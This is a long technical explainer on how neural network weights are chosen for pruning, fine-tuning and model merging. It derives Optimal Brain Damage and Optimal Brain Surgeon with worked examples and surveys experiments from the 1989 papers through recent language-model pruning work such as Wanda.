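# Optimal Brain Surgeon, the lottery ticket hypothesis, and how weights are chosen for pruning, fine-tuning and merging

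## What it means to select weights

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Selecting weights means choosing some of them to treat differently from the rest. An engineer may delete the unimportant ones so that the network takes less memory, train a few and leave the rest unchanged, or choose which learned changes to keep when combining several networks into one. Deletion, usually called pruning, is the oldest of these uses and goes back to the late 1980s.

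Much of the later work builds on two ideas. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which estimates how much a trained network's error would rise if one weight were set to zero and the others were adjusted to compensate. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could be trained alone, from the same starting values, to about the same accuracy as the full network in no more steps.

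### Weights, loss and training

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the sum. This function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is. That measure is the loss, a single number averaged over a set of examples. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, write it as

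$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_n, f(x_n; w)\big)$$

Here $f(x_n; w)$ is the network's output on example $x_n$, $y_n$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the gap between them. The examples are fixed, so the loss depends only on the weights. One can picture the loss as the height of the ground in a landscape with one direction of travel per weight.

The gradient is the list of slopes at the current position, one per weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill, recomputes the slopes and repeats, often many thousands of times. Computing the slopes from all the data at every step would be slow, so practitioners estimate them from a small random batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent. Training from scratch starts from random weights, called the initialization. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from the weights of a model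 already trained on broad data, and trains them further on a narrower and usually much smaller set of examples.

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight. Multiplying the mask and the weights entry by entry, written $m \odot w$, keeps each weight whose mask entry is one and sets the others to zero. Sparsity is the fraction of weights deleted, as defined in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026). Density is the fraction kept, which *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "keep ratio". When a mask determines which weights are trained rather than which are deleted, sparsity is the fraction that stay frozen. Frankle and Carbin, however, use "sparsity" for the fraction of weights that *remain*, so a sparsity of 25% in their paper means that 75% of the weights have been deleted.

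### Curvature, and why weights interact

Suppose a network has a single weight, and training has brought it to the value where the loss is lowest. The slope there is zero, so the gradient is no help in predicting what happens when the weight moves. What matters is how fast the ground rises on either side. Close to its lowest point, a smooth valley looks like a parabola, and moving the weight by a distance $d$ raises the loss by about

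$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, h\, d^2$$

where $h$ is the curvature, the second derivative of the loss. A large $h$ means a narrow valley with steep sides.

Deleting a weight sets it to zero, so $d$ is the weight's size. Deleting a weight of 0.3 in a narrow valley with $h = 10$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.09 = 0.45$. Deleting a weight of 2 in a wide valley with $h = 0.1$ raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 4 = 0.2$. The second weight is almost seven times as large, but deleting it raises the loss less than half as much.

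The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which real training rarely does exactly, and that a parabola approximates the loss well all the way from the weight's current value to zero.

With several weights, the rise in loss has a term for each weight and a term for each pair:

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\, d_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij}\, d_i d_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

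The Hessian, $H$, is the table of all the numbers $h_{ij}$. Its diagonal entries $h_{ii}$ are the one-weight curvatures from before. An off-diagonal entry $h_{ij}$ measures how moving one weight changes the slope for another. If it is nonzero, the two weights can compensate for each other.

If a neuron has two inputs that almost always carry the same value, such as the brightness of two neighboring pixels, its output depends almost entirely on the sum of their weights, so lowering one weight and raising the other by the same amount changes very little. For example, if both weights and both curvatures equal 1 and the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 0.9, deleting the first weight raises the loss by 0.5. Deleting it and increasing the second from 1 to 1.9 raises the loss by only 0.095. Deleting both raises it by 1.9, nearly twice the sum of the increases from deleting each alone. The effect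 of deleting a weight therefore depends on what happens to the others, and a fixed score per weight can overestimate or underestimate it.

The Hessian is hard to use because of its size. For a network with $n$ weights, it has $n^2$ entries. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) put the count at 6.5 million for a digit-recognition network with 2,600 weights, and used only the diagonal. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the count is about $5 \times 10^{19}$. Dropping the off-diagonal entries would be harmless if they were small, but Hassibi and Stork found large ones in every problem they investigated.

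### Three selection problems

The oldest problem is which weights a trained network can do without. As a mask problem, it is to find the mask with $k$ ones that keeps the loss lowest:

$$\min_{m}\; L(m \odot w)$$

Some methods also adjust the surviving weights after deleting the others. Hoefler and colleagues reported that the pruning methods available in 2021 could shrink networks by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy.

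Fine-tuning raises the question of which weights to train. The mask now applies to the update $\delta$ that training adds to the starting weights $w_0$:

$$\min_{m}\,\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{new}}(w_0 + m \odot \delta)$$

A zero in a fine-tuning mask freezes a weight at its pretrained value, so the network still uses it. This is much less disruptive than deleting the weight. The lottery ticket hypothesis uses one mask for both deletion and training. A zero removes a weight before training starts, and training then updates only the weights marked with a one.

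The third problem comes up after fine-tuning is over. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones,

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

so that it records everything fine-tuning changed. Someone who has fine-tuned one copy of an image model on traffic signs and another on satellite photographs can add both task vectors to the original weights and get one model for both jobs, with no further training. Ilharco and colleagues tried this with eight image tasks. Models built from two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialists, while the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%. A natural explanation for the shortfall is that changes learned for one task disturb the others, and this is where selection comes in. Give each task vector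 its own mask, and look for the masks that make the merged model

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_t \lambda_t\, (m_t \odot \tau_t)$$

good at every task at once, where $\lambda_t$ is a scaling factor for task $t$. A zero here returns a weight to its pretrained value as far as that task is concerned. *Variational Task Vector Composition* (2025) is one attempt at choosing which components to keep. One can also make the choice earlier: the method in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) restricts the fine-tuning itself, with the aim of producing task vectors that add together well.

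The same ranking of weights doesn't serve for pruning, fine-tuning and merging. A weight whose removal ruins a model can be a poor choice for training. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested this with "super weights", single weights whose deletion wrecks a language model. In OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights, setting the known super weights to zero multiplied perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 3,663. They then trained only the largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on four-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%.

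The result is striking, but it has two limitations. Subramanian and colleagues picked the weights to train by size, and for most of the thousands in the larger sets, nobody had shown that deleting that weight alone would do harm. They also used the same learning rate (the size of the downhill steps) in every training run, and in a related run the loss climbed from 2 to 202, so some of the failure may be due to instability. Even so, great harm from removing a weight looks like a poor reason to single it out for training.

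In principle one could settle any of these problems by trying every mask. For 100 weights with half of them kept, the number of masks is

$$\binom{100}{50} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{29}$$

A computer that checked a billion masks per second would need about 3.2 trillion years to check them all. In the fine-tuning problem, each check would be a training run. *SparseSwaps* (Zimmer, Roux and colleagues, 2025) notes that choosing the best mask is NP-hard even for a single layer with a simple squared error, so no known method is guaranteed to find it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of weights.

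Most practical methods therefore give every weight a score and keep the top $k$. For 100 weights, that takes 100 scores and a sort. Scoring tends to miss interactions between weights, and Zimmer and colleagues give a small example of the error this can cause. Four weights contribute +10, −1, +9 and −9 to a layer's output, and the current mask deletes the first two. The output is off by 9, for a squared error of 81. The best swap of one deleted weight for one kept weight restores the −1 and deletes the −9, which reduces the squared error to 1. But if the two weights are chosen separately, the best one to restore is the +10, which alone would reduce the squared error to 1, and the best one to delete is the −9, which alone would reduce it to zero. Making both changes leaves the output off by 10, for a squared error of 100, which is worse than before the swap. One remedy, in *Correlation-Aware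 Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), is to delete units one at a time and recompute the score of each remaining candidate given the units already deleted.

### Magnitude pruning

The score that takes the least computation is the weight's absolute value. Magnitude pruning ranks the weights by this score and deletes the smallest until the network reaches the target sparsity. It needs no data or gradients. Le Cun and colleagues considered it a reasonable starting point, but argued for replacing size with saliency, the estimated rise in loss from deleting a weight. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (Roux, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes magnitude pruning as still the default for convolutional networks, which have long been standard for images.

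Pruning by magnitude is sound if every weight has the same curvature and the Hessian's off-diagonal entries are all zero, because the parabola $\tfrac{1}{2} h w^2$ then ranks the weights in the same order as their size. Hassibi and Stork identified this as the rule's hidden assumption, and none of their networks satisfied it. They also doubted that retraining would repair the mistakes. In their two-weight illustration, the magnitude rule deletes the smaller weight and retraining then enlarges the larger one, although the better solution is to delete the larger weight and keep the smaller.

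When magnitude pruning removes the wrong weights from a language model, the usual reason is that some inputs are much larger than others. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a neuron that computes $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $w_1$ is 0.1 and $w_2$ is 1. Magnitude pruning deletes $w_1$ because it is smaller. But if $x_1$ is typically 100 and $x_2$ is typically 1, deleting $w_1$ lowers the output by 10, while deleting $w_2$ would lower it by only 1. Such a difference in inputs is realistic, because in language models with more than roughly 6 billion weights, a few internal signals are about 100 times larger than the rest.

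Sun and colleagues compared magnitude pruning with their own rule, Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. They used each method to delete half the weights in the main layers of Meta's LLaMA language models, then averaged accuracy over seven tasks.

| Model | No pruning | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99% | 46.94% | 54.21% |
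| LLaMA-65B | 66.97% | 62.74% | 66.67% |

Zimmer and colleagues go further and write that magnitude pruning does no better than random pruning on large language models. That seems too strong for the 65-billion-weight model, which lost only about four points, but the smaller model's performance did drop sharply.

Magnitude rankings can also change when the network's function does not. In a ReLU network, one can multiply all the weights leading into a neuron by 10 and divide all the weights leading out of it by 10, and the network computes the same function with a different magnitude ranking. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) applied random rescalings of this kind to a trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier. Magnitude pruning then produced a different mask, and test accuracy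 after retraining dropped sharply. They also built a score that rescaling cannot affect, using the products of the weights along each path through the network. Before rescaling, it did no better than plain magnitude at any level they tried between 10% and 80% of weights removed. Ordinary training apparently leaves the weights of such a network on comparable scales, which may explain a good part of magnitude pruning's success.

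## Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Magnitude pruning works as if the loss had the same curvature for every weight. Optimal Brain Damage ("Damage" below) estimates a separate curvature for each weight, and Optimal Brain Surgeon ("Surgeon" below) also accounts for how the weights interact.

Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon both estimate each weight's saliency without deleting anything. Measuring it directly would require removing each weight in turn, computing the loss over the training data and putting the weight back. Le Cun and colleagues considered this prohibitively laborious, so they predicted the effect on the loss from its shape around the trained weights.

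### Deriving Optimal Brain Damage

A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope there, its curvature and its higher derivatives. If the weights move by a small vector $d$, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L = \sum_i g_i d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii} d_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij} d_i d_j + O(\|d\|^3)$$

where $g_i$ is the slope for weight $i$ and the $h_{ij}$ are the entries of the Hessian. The last term stands for everything that depends on third and higher powers of the movement.

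Le Cun and colleagues made three approximations, each of which removes one term. The "extremal" approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where every slope $g_i$ is zero. Curvatures cannot be negative at a minimum, so in this model a deletion can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. The "diagonal" approximation assumes that deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of what each deletion would do alone, which removes the terms for pairs. The "quadratic" approximation treats the loss as a parabola and removes the higher powers. What remains is

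$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii} d_i^2$$

Deleting weight $k$ means moving it by $-w_k$, so its saliency is

$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}\, w_k^2}{2}$$

The diagonal approximation causes no error when a single weight is deleted and the others stay fixed, because every product $d_i d_j$ with $i \neq j$ is then zero. It causes errors when several weights are deleted together, or when the remaining weights could have been adjusted to compensate.

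The method needs only the diagonal of the Hessian, and a variant of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, supplies it. Let $x_j$ be the output of neuron $j$, $a_i$ the weighted sum entering neuron $i$, and $f$ the non-linear function. On one training example, the curvature for the weight from $j$ to $i$ is $x_j^2$ times $\partial^2 L/\partial a_i^2$. For a hidden neuron, that second factor comes from the next layer:

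$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i^2} \approx f'(a_i)^2 \sum_l w_{li}^2\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_l^2}$$

The sum runs over the neurons $l$ that receive neuron $i$'s output. This formula omits a term containing the second derivative of $f$, so no curvature can come out negative. One then averages the results over the training set. The calculation takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

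The procedure is to train the network to a reasonable solution, compute the saliency of each weight, set some of the weights with the lowest saliencies to zero and freeze them there, then retrain the remaining weights and repeat.

In simple networks, ranking weights by saliency can come close to magnitude pruning. Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, derived the saliencies for a network with one hidden layer and one output. For the weight $w_{ij}$ from input $j$ to hidden neuron $i$, the saliency is $w_{ij}^2 W_i^2$ times an average over the training data, where $W_i$ is the weight from that hidden neuron to the output. If the inputs all follow the same distribution and there are many examples, the average is nearly the same for every first-layer weight. Ranking these weights then requires only the product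 of $|w_{ij}|$ and $|W_i|$, and ranking the output weights requires only their own magnitude. The condition on the inputs is strong, and the outsized signals inside large language models violate it.

### Deriving Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork kept the extremal and quadratic approximations but not the diagonal one. They also let the other weights move. If weight $q$ must become zero and everything else is free to adjust, the problem is to find the movement $d$ that raises the loss least, and then the $q$ for which that rise is smallest:

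$$\min_q\ \min_d\ \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d \quad \text{subject to} \quad e_q^\top d + w_q = 0$$

Here $e_q$ is a vector with a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere, so the constraint simply requires $d_q = -w_q$.

A Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown $\lambda$ attached to the constraint, turns the inner problem into one that ordinary calculus can solve. The function to work with is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d + \lambda\,(e_q^\top d + w_q)$$

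Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $Hd + \lambda e_q = 0$, and therefore $d = -\lambda H^{-1} e_q$. The $q$-th entry of this vector is $-\lambda [H^{-1}]_{qq}$. The constraint requires that entry to equal $-w_q$, so $\lambda = w_q / [H^{-1}]_{qq}$. Putting this back gives the compensating update for all the weights,

$$d = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1} e_q$$

and substituting the update into $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$ gives the saliency:

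$$s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

Optimal Brain Surgeon replaces the $h_{qq}$ in Optimal Brain Damage's formula with $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. $h_{qq}$ is the curvature of the loss when weight $q$ moves and the other weights stay fixed, while $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the curvature when the other weights adjust to keep the loss as low as possible. The second is never larger than the first, and the two are equal when weight $q$ does not interact with the other weights. If the Hessian is diagonal, Surgeon therefore reduces to Damage, and its update leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

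The procedure deletes one weight at a time:

1. Train a reasonably large network to a minimum of the loss.
2. Compute $H^{-1}$.
3. Find the weight with the smallest $s_q$. If that saliency is much smaller than the current loss, continue. Otherwise stop, and retrain if desired.
4. Delete the weight, apply the update to all the others and go back to step 2.

Hassibi and Stork presented the rule in step 3 as one option among many, since the theory gives no criterion for when to stop.

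### An example with three weights

Take a network with the weights and Hessian

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.8 & 0 \\ 1.8 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Weights 1 and 2 interact strongly, and weight 3 interacts with neither. The diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are about 5.26, 1.32 and 1.67, which gives these scores:

| Weight | Size | Damage saliency | Surgeon saliency |
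|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each method removes a different weight. Magnitude pruning removes weight 2, the smallest, and the loss rises by 1.28, the largest increase possible here. Optimal Brain Damage removes weight 3, and the loss rises by 0.30. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes weight 1, raises weight 2 by 0.45 to 1.25, and leaves weight 3 unchanged, so the loss rises by 0.095. Removing weight 1 without updating weight 2 would have raised the loss by 0.50.

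The example needs a third weight, because with only two, Damage and Surgeon always pick the same one. For two weights, the Surgeon saliency works out to

$$s_q = \frac{h_{qq} w_q^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{h_{12}^2}{h_{11}h_{22}}\right)$$

The factor in brackets is the same for both weights, so it shrinks both Damage saliencies in the same proportion and cannot change their order. With only two weights, Surgeon therefore removes the same weight as Damage, and its only advantage is that it updates the other. In the example, the factor is 0.19 and applies to weights 1 and 2 but not to weight 3, so the saliency of weight 1 drops below that of weight 3.

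### Computing the inverse Hessian

Hassibi and Stork avoided directly inverting a matrix with millions of entries by building up its inverse one training example at a time.

Suppose that the network has a single output and that the loss is half the average squared error. Write $o_k$ for the output on example $k$, $t_k$ for the target, and $X_k$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The exact Hessian is

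$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[X_k X_k^\top - (t_k - o_k)\,\nabla^2 o_k\Big]$$

Hassibi and Stork dropped the second part because the errors $t_k - o_k$ are small in a well-trained network. The remaining matrix is a sum of products of gradients. It is closely related to the Fisher information matrix and never has negative curvature. Hassibi and Stork defended the approximation even late in pruning, when the errors are no longer small. They argued that part of the error is noise in the training data, and that keeping the dropped term would make the pruned network fit that noise again.

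Each example now adds one simple matrix to $H$, and a standard identity gives the effect on the inverse:

$$H_{m+1}^{-1} = H_m^{-1} - \frac{H_m^{-1} X_{m+1} X_{m+1}^\top H_m^{-1}}{N + X_{m+1}^\top H_m^{-1} X_{m+1}}, \qquad H_0^{-1} = \alpha^{-1} I$$

With a single weight, the subtraction turns $1/h$ into $1/(h + x^2/N)$. The constant $\alpha$, between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, gives the recursion a starting point. It also mildly penalizes large changes to the weights, which helps keep the update where the parabola is a fair approximation.

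One pass through the data produces $H_N^{-1}$, the inverse that the procedure needs. Each example requires about $n^2$ operations for $n$ weights, so a pass over $N$ examples takes on the order of $Nn^2$ operations, no more than computing $H$ itself. For the digit-recognition network in the Damage paper, which had 2,578 weights and about 9,300 training examples, that is still roughly 60 billion entry updates for each output neuron, and step 4 of the procedure requires a new inverse after every deletion. Memory is also an obstacle, even though the matrix is symmetric and only about half of it needs to be stored.

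### The experiments of 1989 to 1993

Le Cun and colleagues tested Optimal Brain Damage on a network that recognized handwritten zip code digits and printed digits. The network had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 weights, because many connections shared a weight. Deleting the least salient weights first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot.

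They also compared the actual loss with the loss predicted by summing the saliencies of the deleted weights. The prediction held for about 800 deletions, or 30% of the network. After that the actual loss rose faster, which Le Cun and colleagues attributed to the neglected interactions between weights and the larger size of the deleted weights. With retraining, they could remove about 1,500 weights, or about 60%, with almost no change in training or test error.

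Le Cun and colleagues also used a chart of saliencies to redesign a network by hand. The chart showed that several large groups of weights in an earlier 10,000-weight digit network were expendable, so they removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights. Squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set. The network still misclassified fewer test digits than before, so squared error was evidently an imperfect measure of how well it recognized digits.

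Hassibi and Stork began with a much smaller problem, XOR, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They trained a network with nine weights to zero error, then compared which weight each method would delete. Magnitude pruning, Damage and Surgeon each selected a different one. The network still solved the problem perfectly after Surgeon's deletion and update, but retraining could not bring the error back to zero after either of the other deletions. From other random starting points, the other two methods sometimes selected a correct weight, but only Surgeon did so every time.

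XOR is close to a worst case for pruning the wrong weight, because a network this small has almost no spare weights. Networks for the MONK's problems, three benchmark classification tasks from 1991, had more to spare. Hassibi and Stork compared Surgeon with networks that other researchers had trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The last column shows a shortcut from a follow-up paper, *Optimal Brain Surgeon* by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993). The shortcut tracks only five directions of the inverse Hessian, which cuts the computation by a factor of about ten.

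| Problem | Weights before pruning | After Surgeon | After the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 28 |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 27 |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 11 |

Without retraining, Surgeon matched the accuracy of the unpruned networks, with 100% on the test data for MONK 1 and 2 and 97.2% for MONK 3. (The follow-up paper gives 16 weights rather than 15 for MONK 2.) Hassibi and Stork suggested that networks this small could be used to read off the logical rules behind the data. These results show that Surgeon can find very small networks, but the baseline was an unpruned network, so they give little evidence of how Surgeon compares with other pruning rules. The shortcut's poor results are more informative, because they suggest that much of the useful information lay in interactions that five directions could not capture.

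The largest test was NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. The original version had 18,000 weights, but Hassibi and Stork started with 5,546, pruned to 2,438, retrained, and pruned again to 1,560. The test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. This time the procedure included retraining, so the drop in error was not due to the update alone.

Hassibi and colleagues compared Damage and Surgeon on tasks that included separating two overlapping classes of random points with a 64-weight network, trained on 1,000 examples. They retrained the Damage network for 60 passes through the data after each deletion and never retrained the Surgeon network. Damage had a slightly lower training error for the first few deletions, probably because the starting network was not quite at a minimum and retraining brought it closer. Surgeon then had the lower training error until the 24th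 deletion, where its approximation seemed to fail. Surgeon's test error fell steadily to its lowest point after 22 deletions, while Damage's fluctuated and mostly rose.

The gap was larger on a network for controlling the voltage in a photocopier. After pruning from 65 weights to 34, the test error was 0.023 with Optimal Brain Damage and 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon, which was about the same as the original network's 0.0124.

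The training errors are good evidence that Damage chose worse weights to delete, since its network was retrained and still had a higher training error. The test errors are harder to interpret. Hassibi and colleagues thought that retraining made the Damage networks fit noise in the training set, so the comparison mixes the choice of weights with the effect of extra training. This problem is most obvious in a further experiment, where they stopped training early to avoid overfitting and then pruned. Surgeon lowered the test error further, reaching a minimum after 17 deletions, while Damage did not lower it consistently. But retraining a network after stopping it early is likely to bring the overfitting back, whichever weights were deleted.

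Tolstrup reached the opposite conclusion with a large network that predicts which regions of a DNA sequence code for proteins. Optimal Brain Damage was preferable there because it removed more weights with less computation. Both results can be right, because Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the effect of each deletion more accurately, but on a large network with a lot of data, Optimal Brain Damage can run many more rounds in the same computing time.

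### Testing the assumptions

Both derivations assume that training has reached a minimum. Reed and Marks (1999), in the textbook *Neural Smithing*, note that many networks never reach one because people stop training once the error is low enough. They consider this a minor problem, since the gradient term can be added back to the formula. But if the exact Hessian has directions of negative curvature, the saliencies can be negative, and Surgeon's update no longer leads to a minimum.

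Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, did put the slope back. Their score is

$$s_k = \left|-g_k w_k + \tfrac{1}{2} h_{kk} w_k^2\right|$$

with a standard approximation for the curvature. They deleted between 95% and 99% of the weights of three image classifiers in 140 steps, without any retraining between steps. Even a network that starts at a minimum is no longer at one after the first step. The table gives the change in loss right after pruning, for the best setting of each method.

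| Network | Magnitude | Damage | Slope only | Slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 18-layer residual network | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Including the slope made a large difference on two of the three networks. On the third, VGG11, an 11-layer image classifier, the three scores that model the loss tied. The slope alone, which requires no second derivatives, did nearly as well as slope and curvature together. Leaving out the slope can therefore matter when one prunes in many steps without retraining.

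Another assumption is that weights are deleted one at a time. In practice people delete thousands at once, because recomputing everything after each deletion would take too long. In the three-weight example, Surgeon's two lowest scores belong to weights 1 and 2, and they add up to 0.338. But weight 1 scores low only because weight 2 can compensate for its removal, and vice versa, so deleting both at once raises the loss by 3.22. If one deletes weight 1, applies the update and recomputes the scores, the next weight to delete is weight 3, and the total increase in loss is only 0.395.

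Damage would have deleted weights 3 and 1, raising the loss by 0.80, so it can do better than Surgeon when several weights are deleted at once. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) shows this with its own example. When one weight was deleted, Surgeon raised the loss by 0.01 and Damage by 0.25, but when two were deleted at once, Surgeon raised it by 1.99 and Damage by 0.76. An exact inverse Hessian doesn't help, because the error comes from adding up scores that are each calculated as if the other weights were still there.

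Deletions can also cancel. If two weights are 1 and −1, both curvatures are 1 and the off-diagonal entry is 0.9, deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, but deleting both raises it by only 0.1. Damage would predict a rise of 1. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, suspected that neglect of such effects is why magnitude pruning remains so competitive with methods that look better on paper. They wrote out the joint problem, which in the mask notation is

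$$\min_{m,\,d}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_i = -w_i \ \text{wherever}\ m_i = 0$$

with a fixed number of zeros in the mask. Surgeon solves this exactly for a single zero. For more, deleting the best weight at each step is a greedy strategy, and the best pair need not contain the best single weight.

Yu and colleagues make the joint problem tractable by splitting it into two steps. They first choose which weights to prune, treating the remaining weights as fixed. They start from a randomized version of magnitude pruning and swap pruned weights with kept ones as long as doing so lowers the estimated loss by a worthwhile amount. They then update the remaining weights together. Solving each step perfectly would not guarantee the best overall solution, but their selection method outperformed the alternatives at high sparsity.

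The remaining assumption is that the parabola still fits when a weight moves all the way to zero. Reed and Marks checked Optimal Brain Damage's predictions on a small network trained to reproduce its input. At first, low saliency predicted reasonably well that a deletion would do little harm. After partial pruning, the predictions became less accurate, even with retraining and recomputed saliencies, and deleting some low-saliency weights did much more damage than deleting weights with higher scores. Le Cun and colleagues saw the same pattern after 800 deletions, and Hassibi and colleagues after 24. The approximation works best when the network still has many unimportant weights, but the choice of which weight to remove matters least then.

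Pruning in many small steps helps because fewer weights are set to zero at once, and the scores are recomputed on the partly pruned network before the next step. Laurent and colleagues found that using more steps drastically reduced the damage to the loss, and noted that earlier work had often used as few as six. Deleting a constant fraction of the remaining weights at each step also worked better than deleting a constant number, which took roughly ten times as many steps to reach the same result. On the two larger networks, penalizing the size of the deleted weights helped further. A strong enough penalty turns any of these scores into magnitude pruning, so some preference for small weights makes sense when the curvature estimates are unreliable.

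### What retraining can and cannot repair

If the loss is exactly quadratic, perfect retraining after one deletion moves the surviving weights to where Surgeon's update would have put them, and the rise in loss falls to the deleted weight's Surgeon saliency. In the three-weight example, retraining after magnitude pruning raises weight 1 from 1 to 2.44 and cuts the rise in loss from 1.28 to 0.243. Retraining after Damage leaves the rise at 0.30, because changing the other weights cannot compensate for removing weight 3. Magnitude pruning therefore ends up with a smaller rise than Damage, although it had the largest rise of the three methods before retraining. Neither method reaches Surgeon's 0.095, because retraining does not restore a deleted weight.

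The harm from deleting the wrong weight then depends on how many other good solutions the remaining weights allow. In the nine-weight XOR network, they allowed none. Hassibi and Stork expected the same problem in large networks.

Later experiments on bigger networks support this only weakly. Laurent and colleagues retrained all their pruned networks and compared the loss right after pruning with the final error. On the small digit classifier, the rank correlation was 0.67, so networks with lower loss after pruning usually had lower final error. The correlation was only 0.27 on VGG11 and 0.20 on the residual network. In those two networks, one pass through the training data eliminated the difference in training loss between magnitude pruning and their best curvature-based score. After full retraining, the residual network's average errors under all four scores were within 0.1 percentage points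 of each other.

However, retraining could not make up for deleting weights at random. When Laurent and colleagues tried this, the digit classifier ended with an error rate of 47%, and the two larger networks stayed at 90%, which is chance for ten classes. A sensible ranking was essential, but the differences between sensible rankings were small. Laurent and colleagues tested Optimal Brain Damage and its relatives, not Optimal Brain Surgeon, so fully accounting for the interactions between weights might still have made a difference.

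Similar evidence exists for language models. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned half the weights in the main layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then adjusted the remaining weights, one block of layers at a time, to reproduce the original model's internal signals. Pruning raised perplexity to 16.01, and the adjustment lowered it to 8.93. In their tests on models with up to 72 billion weights, the gap between elaborate and simple pruning rules after adjustment shrank as the models grew. Surgeon carefully chooses which weight to remove and adjusts all the others, and in very large models the adjustment seems to be more valuable than the choice.

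## Estimating curvature with the Fisher information

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian that Optimal Brain Surgeon needs has $10^{18}$ entries. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of them is enough, but that would still take two million terabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with four gigabytes for the weights. Inverting the matrix by standard methods would take on the order of $10^{27}$ operations. Methods that use curvature for modern networks therefore have to approximate it, and most start from the Fisher information, a statistical quantity that requires only first derivatives.

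### From Surgeon's gradients to the Fisher matrix

Hassibi and Stork replaced the Hessian with the average of $X_k X_k^\top$, where $X_k$ is the gradient of the output on example $k$. They pointed out that statisticians make the same approximation in Fisher's method of scoring, and that using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, leads to the Fisher matrix itself.

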